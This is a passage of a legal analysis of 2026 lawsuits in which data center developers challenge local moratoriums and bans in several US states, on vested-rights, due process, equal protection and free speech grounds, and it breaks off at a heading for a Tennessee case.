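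In its other claims, Eco TIP West LLC assumed that the moratorium was valid and asked the judge to let this project proceed. One claim relied on the zoning document of October 2025. Under section 160D-108, an issued permit is enough to protect a project, so Eco TIP would not need to prove any spending. But the statute defines a permit as an approval that an owner must obtain before starting work, and Eco TIP requested this document because Duke Energy wanted it. The county could therefore argue that the document is an interpretation of the code and not a permit, although the county gave it a permit number. Eco TIP also argues that the determination became final and binding because nobody appealed within 30 days.

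Eco TIP also relied on the money it had spent. Its attached invoices for $11,313,768 document the amount well, but the connection to a data center is less clear. Apart from the zoning document, the permits the company lists date from 2022 and 2023. They cover demolition, grading, stormwater, driveways and utility lines, most of which a car factory would have needed too. The county could argue that Eco TIP spent the money preparing an industrial park for any future occupant. The company responds that state law counts demolition and grading as development, and that it held valid approvals for both. The exemption does not expressly require the earlier approval to name the final use of the site, which helps Eco TIP.

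The site plan Eco TIP filed on the afternoon of the vote is a weaker basis for protection. The company argued that the permit choice law entitled it to an immediate decision, but the moratorium statute refers to the time when processing resumes. Eco TIP also conceded that the zoning ordinance did not require the review it sought with the plan, though it says county staff told it to apply.

The suit also included a due process claim under Section 1983, for which the company sought damages.

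### The September ruling

In September 2026, a state judge exempted Eco TIP from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Arnold & Porter's survey had listed the case as undecided a month earlier.

The ruling appears to exempt only this project and leave the moratorium in force for others, at least until it expires in February 2027. Law360 also says the judge "rejected" the moratorium, which could suggest a broader decision, but a judge who had struck it down for everyone would not have needed to exempt one company. The legal ground for the exemption and whether the county appealed are both unconfirmed.

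How much the ruling helps other developers depends on its legal ground. If the judge relied on the $11 million, it helps the relatively few companies that have already done extensive work on a site. If the judge treated the October document as a permit, a company could protect a project in North Carolina with a letter like the one the county produced in a few days. Either way, a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, though lawyers for developers and counties will cite it.

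Many other developers could raise the same arguments, because the exemptions in section 160D-107 apply to all moratoriums adopted under that statute. WFAE (2026) lists moratoriums in the surrounding Triangle region in Durham and Orange counties, Raleigh, Apex, Wendell and Cary, where the town council chose an 18-month moratorium. Thomae (2026), in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, found communities from Charlotte to the small coastal city of Boiling Spring Lakes blocking data centers.

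Some officials have become more cautious. A proposed moratorium failed in Forsyth County around the start of October after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

On October 28 Amanda Robertson, who chairs Chatham's board of commissioners, joined environmental activists in asking Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make the request and included Forsyth among the earlier five. A statewide moratorium would move the legal risk away from counties, but it might not stop Eco TIP, because only the legislature can rewrite the statutes on vested rights.

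### The assurances in DeKalb County

Shadowbox Studios has to show that it acquired a right to build before DeKalb County's moratorium began, and it depends mainly on what county staff told it. It can't rely on a last-minute filing as Eco TIP did, because the moratorium was already eleven months old when planning staff declined to process its application.

In a $30 million suit that WSB-TV reported on August 10, Shadowbox accuses the county of misleading it for three years. An early piece of evidence is an email from roughly two years before the moratorium, in which the planning department treated data centers as "communications" and wrote that the use "would be granted by right".

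Shadowbox's lawyer, Simon Bloom, says the planning department gave three such confirmations, all in writing. Bloom told 95.5 WSB that the company spent $37 million developing the land before the county adopted the moratorium, which he called "defective on its face".

On August 11, WSB-TV reported that a second company, whose name is unconfirmed, had made a similar complaint. Both companies said the promises came months before the county began formally consulting residents, and that they had since spent millions of dollars preparing land.

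The county's formal answer to the suit is also unconfirmed. The commissioners did not discuss the projects at their August 11 meeting, where residents in "No Data Campus" shirts asked for an independent health and environmental study. The county extended the moratorium for time to study infrastructure and draft regulations, according to *DeKalb County data center freeze extended* (Dukes, 2026).

Commissioner Nicole Massiah had suspected for months that officials were making written promises to developers. The Board of Commissioners never approved those promises, WSB-TV reported, and the county is likely to cite this in its defense.

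In September the county upheld the denial of Shadowbox's plans. Eric Hubbard, a member of the Zoning Board of Appeals, said the board was "not the proper venue" for a dispute over the moratorium and that the courts should handle it. Shadowbox is continuing its case in Superior Court, Georgia's general trial court. No ruling on the vested right has been reported.

### When Georgia law protects reliance on officials

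Georgia law is unusually favorable to developers on this point. In *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981), the Georgia Supreme Court held that an owner can acquire a vested right before it has any permit. The owner must have substantially changed its position by spending money because it expected a permit, based on both the existing zoning ordinance and zoning officials' assurances. The county must then issue the permit even if the ordinance has since changed.

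In Georgia, a developer cannot rely on an official's assurance that has no support in the ordinance, such as a planner's promise of a use that the ordinance forbids, even if the promise was sincere. Under section 45-6-5 of the state code, public officers cannot bind the public by using powers that the law has not given them, and everyone who deals with them must take notice of the limits on their powers.

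The Shadowbox case may therefore depend on whether DeKalb's code lets the planning department decide which listed category best fits an unlisted use. If it does, the email was an official decision that did not need the commissioners' approval. If it does not, or if "communications" was an unreasonable reading of the code, the county can argue that Shadowbox relied on a mistake.

Shadowbox also has to show that it spent the money because of the assurances. Money that it spent before the first email would not count as reliance, nor would money for work that it would have done anyway for its existing studio, which is next to the proposed data center site. Bloom's figure of $37 million is a lawyer's public statement that the county has not yet tested in court. Even a much smaller sum could be substantial, though, so the county would have to discredit most of the $37 million.

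A ruling for Shadowbox would matter beyond DeKalb because Cobb, Cherokee and Clayton counties near Atlanta have adopted similar moratoriums, and their planning staff may have answered the same questions from other developers.

### Why local governments resist early protection

Local governments argue that an elected council must be able to change the law when circumstances change. A developer can get a zoning letter cheaply, without detailed plans and often without notice to neighbors. If such a letter locked in the existing rules, developers could collect letters for many sites and hold on to old zoning for years, even for projects they might never build. Residents would learn of the question only after a planner had settled it. Eco TIP emphasizes that nobody appealed Chatham's zoning document, for example, but residents who had never heard of it had little chance to appeal.

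Companies routinely buy options, commission studies and clear land before they know whether a project will go ahead. Local governments regard this early spending as an ordinary business risk, taken in return for a possible profit. A rule that requires a permit and real construction gives them a clear date when a project becomes protected, and it keeps weak claims out of court.

Developers answer that a large data center requires years of spending before construction, and that utilities and lenders want proof of zoning at the start. Duke Energy would not keep Eco TIP's place in the queue without that proof. A planning department that is unsure how its code treats data centers can say so, or can state in the letter that the rules may change. Developers consider it unfair to let the council withdraw an unqualified answer when officials knew that a company would spend millions because of it.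 WilmerHale therefore advises clients to obtain key permits early and document the money they spend in reliance on them.

Announcing a moratorium weeks in advance gives developers time to file applications before the vote, as Eco TIP did. A council can avoid this by moving quickly and quietly, but it is then more likely to make drafting errors and be accused of secrecy. Eco TIP accused Chatham of both, even though the county gave three weeks' notice of its hearing.

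A local government can avoid much of this conflict by exempting projects that are already well advanced. Lowell, Massachusetts, did so only after it was sued. Its council voted in March to halt the building and expansion of data centers for 360 days, and the Markley Group, which has run a data center in the city since 2015, filed a lawsuit. The two sides then agreed that Markley could proceed with expansion plans that predated the moratorium, according to GBH (2026). But GBH reported in August that a court had ordered a pause in the expansion, and Markley also faces a class action over noise.

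## Due process claims

Eco TIP and Shadowbox rely mainly on state law to protect their projects. A developer can also invoke the Fourteenth Amendment of the US Constitution, which forbids states, and therefore towns and counties, from taking anyone's property "without due process of law". One advantage is that a developer can win damages under Section 1983, while a state court that recognizes a vested right may only let the project go ahead. Developers across the country have made due process claims in federal court, arguing that moratoriums expressly target them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

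A developer must first show that it had a protected property interest, meaning a legal entitlement to whatever the government took away. It can then bring a procedural due process claim, alleging that officials gave it no notice or hearing, a substantive due process claim, alleging that the decision was arbitrary regardless of the procedure officials followed, or both. Many land-use cases end before a judge reaches either claim because the developer had no such entitlement.

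### The entitlement test

The test comes from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. When the university declined to rehire him, it gave him no reasons or hearing. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require a hearing, because neither his contract nor state law promised him a second year. To have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs more than a "unilateral expectation" of it and must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement". The Constitution protects such entitlements, but they come from other sources, usually state law.

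A developer with a pending application is often in Roth's position. It may have good reason to expect an approval, but nothing yet obliges the government to grant one. The developer may own the land or have a contract to buy it, and both are property, but neither includes a right to every use of the land. The developer therefore has to show that it was entitled to the approval itself.

Whether a developer has a property interest usually depends on how much discretion officials had. In *EJS Properties v. City of Toledo* (2012), a developer sued after the city council refused to rezone a site for a school. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the developer had no property interest in the rezoning because the council was free to refuse it. A developer who needs a special permit for a data center faces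 the same difficulty.

A developer's due process claim is stronger if the zoning code allows the project by right, because an applicant whose plans comply with the code has the claim of entitlement that *Roth* requires. But unless state law has already fixed the rules for the project, a valid moratorium removes that entitlement before anyone has approved the plans. The federal claim therefore often depends on the state's rule on vested rights. An applicant in Washington State, where a complete application is enough to vest rights, has a much better due process claim than the same applicant in a state that requires construction.

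The application also has to be complete. Monroe Township, New Jersey, argues that Hexa Builders' application was incomplete because it lacked a certificate from the Pinelands authorities, which a state regulation requires for land in that protected area. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, Hexa admits that it did not obtain a new certificate for the data center but says an earlier warehouse application made one unnecessary. Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Cave City, Kentucky, has asked a state judge to dismiss Kentucky Industrial Alliance's challenge to a one-year moratorium, arguing that the company never submitted a valid development plan. An applicant that had not met the existing requirements can hardly claim an entitlement under them, so local governments have good reason to look for such gaps.

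### Notice and a hearing

A developer is normally entitled to notice and a chance to be heard before officials take away its property interest. The hearing need not resemble a trial. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. A developer that spoke at a public hearing and could appeal to a zoning board will struggle to show that it was entitled to more procedure.

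Due process does not require individual hearings for general legislation. Two Supreme Court cases from Denver show when a hearing is required. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city charged particular landowners for paving a street, and the Court held that they were entitled to argue against their individual charges. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a state board raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent. The Court held that no owner had a right to a hearing, because a rule for a whole city affects too many people for each to be heard, and that owners were protected instead through the political process.

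A local government will argue that a moratorium on every data center within its borders is legislation, which under *Bi-Metallic* requires no individual hearings. Developers reply that if only one project is pending and the council halts "all data centers" to stop it, the moratorium is an individual decision in legislative form, and the company should have had its own hearing.

The Sixth Circuit accepted a version of this reply in a Michigan case, *Nasierowski Bros. Investment Co. v. City of Sterling Heights* (1991). The city had rezoned a company's parcel while adopting a broader ordinance, without giving the company notice of the change or a chance to respond. The court held that officials must offer a hearing when a decision affects a small number of people on individual grounds, even if a council makes it by ordinance. The company had relied on the city's representations and spent money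 on its project, so it had a property interest.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a moratorium was an individual decision. Councils rarely think about data centers until somebody proposes one, so the first moratorium in a small city will often affect only one applicant. Brian Connolly, a real estate researcher at the University of Michigan, told the local news site Planet Detroit that a local government is naturally "not going to adopt a moratorium until there is some … threat" of the use coming to town. Stronger evidence would be a definition drawn to fit the developer's project, an exemption for its competitors, or officials' statements that they meant to block its application.

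A developer that wins a procedural due process claim may still gain little, because courts usually just order the council to hold the hearing it skipped, and the council can then make the same decision again. The Supreme Court held in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) that a plaintiff who proves a procedural violation but no actual injury can recover only nominal damages, such as one dollar. To recover its lost investment, a developer has to show that a proper hearing would have changed the outcome.

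### Arbitrary decisions

A substantive due process claim offers more because it challenges the decision itself, but it is very hard to win. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), which established that zoning is constitutional, the Supreme Court said that a zoning law is invalid only if it is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or welfare. Courts now usually apply rational-basis review to zoning legislation and uphold a law if any legitimate purpose could justify it. Giving a council time to write rules on noise, generators and electricity use is clearly a legitimate purpose.

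When a plaintiff challenges a decision about a particular property, some courts ask whether the government's conduct "shocks the conscience". In a case described in FindLaw's *Civil Rights*, residents challenged a rezoning for a Super Kmart store under this standard. The judge ruled against them because they had asserted but not shown that the council was arbitrary. In the Toledo case, the developer alleged that a council member had demanded $100,000 for a local retirement fund in return for his support. The Sixth Circuit found this conduct reprehensible but held that it did not shock the conscience.

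The law firm Vorys considers a claim more promising if the moratorium has no sound factual basis or resulted more from political pressure than from planning. Public opposition preceded many of the 2026 moratoriums, so developers will have evidence of pressure. But residents who object to noise or diesel exhaust are also describing effects that zoning is meant to control, and a judge applying rational-basis review does not ask which of the council's motives mattered most.

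In Michigan, a developer claiming a violation of substantive due process does not have to prove that its land has become useless. The Michigan Court of Appeals explained in 2019 that this burden applies when an owner alleges a confiscation or taking, which is a separate claim. Owners can still lose on due process. In *CBC Joint Venture v City of the Village of Clarkston* (2018), a zoning dispute, the trial judge ruled for the owner on substantive due process and equal protection, but the Court of Appeals ordered judgment for the city on every count.

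### Pratt Land & Development v. Chattanooga

A federal judge in Tennessee addressed these questions in a 2022 decision, after both sides had gathered evidence. Pratt Land & Development bought the 2.6-acre clubhouse site of a former golf course in Chattanooga in 2018 and sought approval for multifamily housing. Neighbors organized against it. In October 2018 the city adopted an ordinance that kept the parcel in its C-2 commercial zone but limited it to offices and the uses that an earlier commercial zone had allowed. These limits excluded general residential use.

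The city's justification was that it had moved the parcel into the C-2 zone in a 2002 mass rezoning whose legal notice did not list individual addresses. Council member Henderson argued that the city should correct the mistake.

Pratt claimed a vested right in the C-2 zoning and said its hearing had been meaningless because the council deferred to the district's council member. The court granted the city summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on both due process claims, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2022). The court held that a right vests in Tennessee only after substantial construction or after the owner takes on substantial liabilities directly related to construction, and Pratt had no evidence of such liabilities. The company had also received actual notice and a chance to speak, so its procedural claim would have been doubtful even if its right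 had vested. The substantive claim failed because correcting the 2002 notice was a rational reason for the ordinance.

The Chattanooga ordinance applied to a single parcel, and the city adopted it while the owner, Pratt, was seeking approval for a project that neighbors opposed. Developers now cite much the same facts to show that a moratorium targeted them, but Pratt's due process claims failed, although its takings claims survived for trial. DC BLOX met a similar obstacle in Nashville, where the judge found its account of its property interest inconsistent.

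Pratt's loss is only a partial guide to the moratorium cases. Few local governments can cite a defective notice, as Chattanooga did, and some developers say they never got a hearing like Pratt's. But a council writing its first data center rules has a more ordinary planning reason than Chattanooga had, and a judge is unlikely to require a stronger justification from it.

### Raeden and Cal Realty v. Gibraltar

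Gibraltar has just under 5,000 residents. Raeden applied in February 2026 to put its 100-megawatt data center in an existing building on the former McLouth Steel property, now a steel-processing site. Cal Realty owns the land and has agreed to sell it to Raeden if the data center is approved. The city council adopted a one-year moratorium on March 9. Raeden and Cal Realty sued on August 17, and the case went to federal judge Robert White, Planet Detroit reported.

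The companies allege that the council adopted the moratorium "specifically to suspend or defeat review of plaintiffs' pending application" (Oladimeji, 2026, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*). They also argue that the council adopted it by resolution, which the city charter does not allow for amending the zoning ordinance. Finally, they argue that the moratorium violates the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, which restricts a local government's power to exclude a land use completely.

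The full list of counts is unconfirmed, as is whether the companies pleaded procedural due process, substantive due process or both. Connolly's remark that the city risks paying damages and attorneys' fees suggests a claim under Section 1983. The city had not answered the complaint by August 25, and its administrator, Rachel Witherspoon, declined to comment. No answer or ruling has been reported since.

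Michigan's rule on vested rights is a serious problem for the companies. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court held that even a permit holder had no vested right when it had done only preliminary work, such as ordering plans and having the land surveyed. In *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township* (1984), the state's Court of Appeals described a building permit or its equivalent as indispensable to a vested right. Raeden had an application under review, with no reported permit or construction. Its contract also lets it avoid buying the land if the city refuses approval, which leaves it with less evidence that it relied on the old rules.

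The companies have a better argument under the zoning act, which requires approval of a site plan that contains the necessary information and complies with the zoning ordinance and other applicable law. If a data center was a permitted use and Raeden's plan complied, the city had no discretion to refuse it on March 8.

It is unclear whether the code permitted a data center, although Planet Detroit, citing a city fact sheet, reported that the site's zoning permits one. In the City of Gibraltar's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), officials responded to that question without saying yes or no. They placed the property in the M-2 medium industrial district and cited a section that permits "research and development facilities, technical centers and laboratories". Raeden could argue that its project is a technical center. The city could respond that the company provides buildings and equipment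 for customers' servers, which is neither research nor laboratory work. The fact sheet shows that officials knew of a plausible reading in Raeden's favor, but its latest version dates from March 31, so Raeden cannot have relied on that version when it applied.

Even if the code did permit a data center, the companies must still explain why the moratorium did not end their entitlement. They argue that the moratorium, which the council passed as a resolution, was really a zoning amendment. Michigan requires a public hearing before a local government amends its zoning ordinance, while a council can pass a resolution at an ordinary meeting. If the companies are right, the moratorium may be void, and the old code would still entitle them to a decision. Gibraltar can reply that it left the ordinance alone and only suspended applications for a year. The companies point to the text, which prohibits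 the "establishment and use" of data centers and so appears to do more than delay applications.

Michigan courts normally apply the zoning ordinance in force when they decide a case, but they may refuse to apply a change that a local government made in bad faith and with unjustified delay (*Landon Holdings v. Grattan Township*, Mich. Ct. App. 2003). The allegation about motive fits this exception. Judges developed the exception mainly for ordinances that local governments changed to defeat a pending lawsuit. Gibraltar acted five months before Raeden sued, and only weeks after Raeden applied, so "unjustified delay" will be difficult to prove.

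The city also has evidence that it wanted to write rules. Two weeks after the vote, the council approved a proposal from the planning consultancy McKenna to draft specific requirements for data centers, according to the City of Gibraltar's *Data Center FAQ* (2026). Raeden can argue that the city hired a consultant only after stopping the project. But for a substantive due process claim, a real study is probably enough to make a one-year halt rational.

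The procedural claim depends partly on what Raeden says it lost. Its spokesperson, Kenyatta Mitchell, told Planet Detroit that the core question is whether an application filed in good faith under existing rules "receives the review process required by city ordinance". Federal courts generally do not treat a right to a procedure as property, so the companies will have to argue that the review would have obliged the city to approve the plan. *Nasierowski* would help them show that a decision about one project required a hearing, but they would first need to establish a property interest, through either reliance like that of the company in that case or an entitlement under the code. It is unconfirmed whether the council gave them notice before the March 9 vote.

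On the known facts, the state-law arguments look stronger than a due process claim, which would probably succeed only if they did. Connolly suspects that the companies sued mainly to get the city to negotiate. He said they may also have sued so that they could amend the suit if Gibraltar adopts rules they dislike. In his view, moratoriums that respond to a new land use tend to survive in court unless a local government keeps extending them. Gibraltar's moratorium is due to expire in March 2027, possibly before a ruling.

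Wixom Industrial One, a developer in the Detroit suburb of Wixom, filed a similar suit on August 7. According to *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026), the city council had refused to exempt the company from a six-month moratorium, which the company says violates the state zoning act. Planet Detroit reported that the city was considering finishing its data center rules early. That could end the dispute without a decision on Michigan law.

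### The suit against the City of Imperial

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, a Southern California developer, has made a due process claim in a dispute that does not involve a moratorium. It sued the City of Imperial, a council member and three senior officials in federal court on January 9, 2026, alleging a "bad-faith campaign of administrative obstruction". *Verified Civil Rights Complaint* (Rucci, 2026) claims violation of procedural due process, First Amendment retaliation, a class-of-one equal protection violation and municipal liability.

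The company says its $10 billion project was allowed by right on industrial land because the code permits "business, professional, and research offices" there. It also relies on a rule that treats a site plan as approved if the planning director does not act within 15 days. The company says the city missed that deadline on three applications in 2025, and that each resulting approval became the company's property. The city instead demanded environmental review and a change to the code.

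If the application was automatically approved, the company has a much stronger entitlement than a pending application would give it. But the 15-day period starts when the director deems an application complete, and the company counts its first deadline from the day it filed. The city could argue that the period never started. The company must also persuade the court that a data center is an office, or that the city had to treat it as similar to a listed use. No ruling in this suit has been reported.

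The company meanwhile moved its project onto neighboring county land. Imperial County approved the project but later adopted a moratorium, which the company successfully challenged in the state case heard on July 28. In August, Judge Jeffrey Jones found that the county had not identified the required "current and immediate threat". The county had cited general concerns and a possible conflict with rules it was still considering. The Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) directed the county to stop enforcing both the original ordinance and a second one meant to strengthen it. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reported the ruling on September 22.

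The missing findings were enough to defeat the moratorium, so Jones did not decide whether it improperly targeted the company. He also declined to order the county to process the applications in a particular way. Because the company won without proving a property interest or a bad motive, state limits on moratoriums, where they exist, look like a more practical basis for a challenge than due process.

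Another judge, L. Brooks Anderholt, later ruled that the county had illegally shielded the project from state environmental review, according to *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026). The county had treated the permits as ministerial, meaning that officials had only to check the plans against fixed standards. *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the court rejected that approach. The decision concerns the county's permits and does not settle how the city's code works, but the company also assumes in its due process claim against the city that approval was ministerial.

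## Equal protection claims

The Fourteenth Amendment also forbids states and local governments to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", so they must not treat similar parties differently without an adequate reason. Developers often add an equal protection claim to a due process claim because the equal protection claim does not require a protected property interest. The Tennessee Court of Appeals noted in *Consolidated Waste Systems, LLC v. Metro Government of Nashville and Davidson County* (2005), a landfill case, that an objection about the company's property interest did not apply to its equal protection claim. The developer must still identify a similar party that the government treated better.

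Some developers compare data centers as a class with other land uses, such as warehouses or factories. Others bring class-of-one claims, saying officials singled them out without a rational reason. DC BLOX, for example, alleged that Nashville let another application continue.

### Data centers compared with other uses

A developer that makes the broader claim must identify a rule that treats data centers worse than another use and show that the two uses are alike in the ways that matter to the rule's purpose. If a council wants to limit electricity demand, a factory is a good comparison only if it draws a similar amount of power. In *Congregation Kol Ami v. Abington Township* (2002), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, told judges in zoning cases to decide first whether the uses are similarly situated. The local government has to justify treating them differently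 only if they are.

Courts apply rational-basis review, a lenient standard, because data center developers are not a group that the Constitution specially protects, as it does racial minorities. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the challenger must rule out every conceivable justification for the rule. The government needs no evidence, and its lawyers may offer a reason that lawmakers did not have in mind. Lawmakers may also address one problem at a time. A developer could therefore prove that a sawmill is as loud as its data center and still lose, because the council might have been concerned about electricity use or might have planned to regulate sawmills later.

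Challengers occasionally win. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities but not for hospitals or fraternity houses. The city cited the number of residents, the site's location on a flood plain and neighbors' fears. The Supreme Court found that the practical concerns applied equally to the uses the city allowed, and that neighbors' negative attitudes were not a legitimate reason. It concluded that the requirement rested on irrational prejudice.

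### One developer compared with another

The leading class-of-one case is *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the public water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement across her land, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She said officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court allowed her equal protection claim to proceed because she had alleged that the village intentionally treated her differently from similar owners and had no rational basis for doing so. She did not have to prove ill will. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried that ordinary zoning mistakes would become constitutional cases. He thought the alleged ill will distinguished Olech's case from those.

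Lower courts have since kept the claim narrow by requiring a close match between the plaintiff and the party that was treated better. The Third Circuit requires the two to be alike in all relevant aspects, and the Sixth Circuit in all material respects. A data center developer would ideally point to a project of similar size and power demand, in the same zoning district and at the same stage of review. A project that received its permit a year before the moratorium is a poor comparison because the council was applying different rules then.

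An equal protection claim is harder to make against a ban or moratorium on all data centers, because it treats them all alike. If only one company has applied, there may be no other developer to compare it with. The claim is more plausible if the government exempts a competitor. For example, Inver Grove Heights approved an exemption for one proposed data center, which could help a similar developer that did not receive one.

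### How a landfill company won in Nashville

Consolidated Waste Systems wanted to build a landfill for construction and demolition waste in Davidson County, where the Metropolitan Government of Nashville (Metro) is the local authority. The company held a lease and an option to buy 138.6 acres of industrial land, where the zoning code allowed such landfills by right. In March 2000, the Metro Council adopted two ordinances that together barred these landfills within two miles of a school or park. The site was too close to a park, but Metro's codes department told the company that its plan met every other zoning requirement.

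The company challenged the ordinances on their face, not just for their effect on its land. A trial judge found that they violated equal protection and substantive due process, and the Tennessee Court of Appeals affirmed under the state and federal constitutions. Both courts accepted that protecting schools and parks from dust, noise and trucks was a legitimate purpose, but Metro could not explain why only this kind of landfill needed a two-mile buffer.

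The evidence against Metro came largely from its own officials and admissions. Metro did not dispute that sanitary landfills, which take household garbage, posed greater risks, yet those landfills needed no such buffer. Its interim public works director testified that other landfills should face similar restrictions. The planning commission had recommended against both ordinances because it found no planning basis for the distance, which the council had cut from three miles to two. Metro also allowed schools and parks to open within two miles of an existing landfill.

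Metro argued that the council did not need a buffer for sanitary landfills because it had to approve each one anyway. The appeals court rejected this argument because the council would have to judge those applications under existing rules and could not create a buffer for a particular project.

The company could win because it could compare one landfill with another and show that the favored one was worse on the harms Metro cited. It also won on a full record, after officials had testified, while most data center suits are still at the complaint stage. A data center developer would need to show something similar, for example that a council acted against its planners' advice by restricting data centers because of generator noise while allowing louder generators next door.

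The judges also held Metro to a stricter standard than the one in *Beach Communications*, which lets a government rely on reasonable speculation. They faulted Metro for offering no proof that two miles would achieve its goals when another distance would not. A federal judge does not have to follow a state court's reading of the US Constitution, and might have accepted Metro's explanation.

The landfill company also gained little practical benefit from its victory. The trial judge denied it both damages and an injunction because it had no vested right. Metro had also replaced the ordinances before the appeals court ruled. The company did keep its attorney's fees award. A developer can therefore win an equal protection claim without a property interest, but it may get only a declaration that the rule is invalid.

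### Hexa Builders v. Monroe Township

In March 2025, Monroe Township, in southern New Jersey, amended the redevelopment plan for Hexa Builders' site to allow data centers, which it later banned. On January 8, 2026, the township's planning board approved two warehouses there, of about 522,000 and 1.1 million square feet, according to *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds* (Janoski, 2026). Hexa planned to eventually turn the larger one into a data center.

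The township council then asked the planning board to write standards for data centers, covering noise, emissions, water use, utility capacity and other effects. The resulting ordinance was on the March 11 agenda, but the council pulled it (McKillop, *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, 2026). After that meeting, the mayor and council members met with environmental groups and decided to ban data centers instead, according to Follow South Jersey's *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (2026).

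On April 8, the day the township introduced a ban on data centers in every zoning district, Hexa applied to convert one of its approved warehouses into a data center of about 1 million square feet. The council adopted the ban on April 22, along with an ordinance that removed data centers from Hexa's redevelopment plan. On May 12, one day before the ban took effect, the planning board found the application incomplete. The board did not judge the plans themselves, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026) describes the decision as a denial.

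Hexa sued on June 5, bringing twenty counts and demanding more than $300 million. It argues that three decisions violated equal protection: the change to the redevelopment plan, the ban, and the finding that its application was incomplete. Hexa says the township treated it worse than warehouses of similar size and other facilities that use a lot of water, even though its project would have similar effects on the environment and landscape.

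The township approved a Hexa warehouse of about the same size on the same site, so it can hardly object to a data center there because of its size. But a data center differs from a warehouse in its electricity use, cooling and constant noise, and a council would give those reasons for treating data centers separately. The landfill company in Nashville could show that the uses Metro favored did more harm. Hexa would need to find a permitted use in Monroe that draws as much power and water or makes as much noise. Whether Hexa has named one is unconfirmed.

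According to McKillop, the township argues that Hexa cannot identify a similar party that the township treated better, and that Hexa's own complaint contains rational reasons for regulating data centers as a distinct use. The abandoned standards support the second argument because they list the harms that concerned the council. They also show that a milder rule was available, and Hexa said it was willing to comply with them. Hexa's lawyer, Jim Maley, complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that nobody had offered scientific reasons for the ban. But rational-basis review does not require the township to choose the mildest rule or to offer scientific reasons.

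To challenge the finding of incompleteness on equal protection grounds, Hexa would have to show that the planning board accepted applications from other developers in the Pinelands area that lacked the same certificate. If state rules required the certificate, the board had an obvious rational basis for its decision.

### The free speech count and the dispute over courts

Hexa also claims that the ban violates the First Amendment. It argues that data centers are "a medium of expression" because they carry emails, text messages and social media. It does not allege that the township restricted Hexa's own speech. *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) offers some precedent for protecting the physical means of communication. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax fell on publishers, while Monroe's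 ban applies to a kind of building regardless of what its computers do.

Ronald Chen, a constitutional scholar at Rutgers Law School, told Janoski that the claim was unlikely to succeed because a data center does not generate content. He said that if a court accepted it, virtually every utility that helps people communicate would gain First Amendment protection. Todd Gelfand, who represents the mayor and council, similarly told the court that a use does not become speech merely because it supports electronic communication.

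The ban may be open to a more conventional First Amendment argument because it makes even applying for approval of a data center a violation. The amendment separately protects the right to petition the government, and a permit application is arguably a petition. It is unconfirmed whether Hexa makes this argument.

The township moved the case from state to federal court on July 6. On July 28 Gelfand asked Judge Edward Kiel for permission to file a motion to dismiss. In early August, Maley asked Kiel to send most of the complaint back to state court and to reject the township's request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026).

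Both sides are willing to let a state court decide the land-use claims. But the township wants Kiel to dismiss the federal claims first and then leave the rest of the case to the state court, while Hexa wants the state court to rule before Kiel does.

No ruling on either request has been reported. On November 10, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed an *amicus* brief, a submission from non-parties, on behalf of law professors and public interest groups, including the privacy organization EPIC. Tech Justice Law (2026) argues that Hexa's First Amendment theory would subject ordinary zoning of warehouses and power plants to constitutional scrutiny.

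### Andover and the other New Jersey bans

About a month after Monroe was sued, Andover Township in northern New Jersey became the second township in the state to face such a suit. National Land Developers sued on July 10 over an ordinance that bans data centers throughout the township and repeals two earlier ordinances that allowed and regulated them, according to WRNJ Radio's *Developer files lawsuit challenging Andover Township data center ordinance* (2026). As in Monroe, officials had prepared for data centers but decided against them after residents objected.

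The Andover suit has more basic problems. InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover* reports that the landowner has no plans for a data center and prefers a warehouse the township has already approved. The township also says the developer never formally served it with the complaint. A state court was due to hear the township's motion to dismiss, but the outcome is unconfirmed. News From The States reported that by August a developer had also sued Montgomery, accusing its officials of acting on "public hysteria".

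More than 120 New Jersey towns had banned data centers by December 2, according to *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026). A decision on Monroe's ban would matter to many of them, especially if the court based it on the comparison with warehouses.

### ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County

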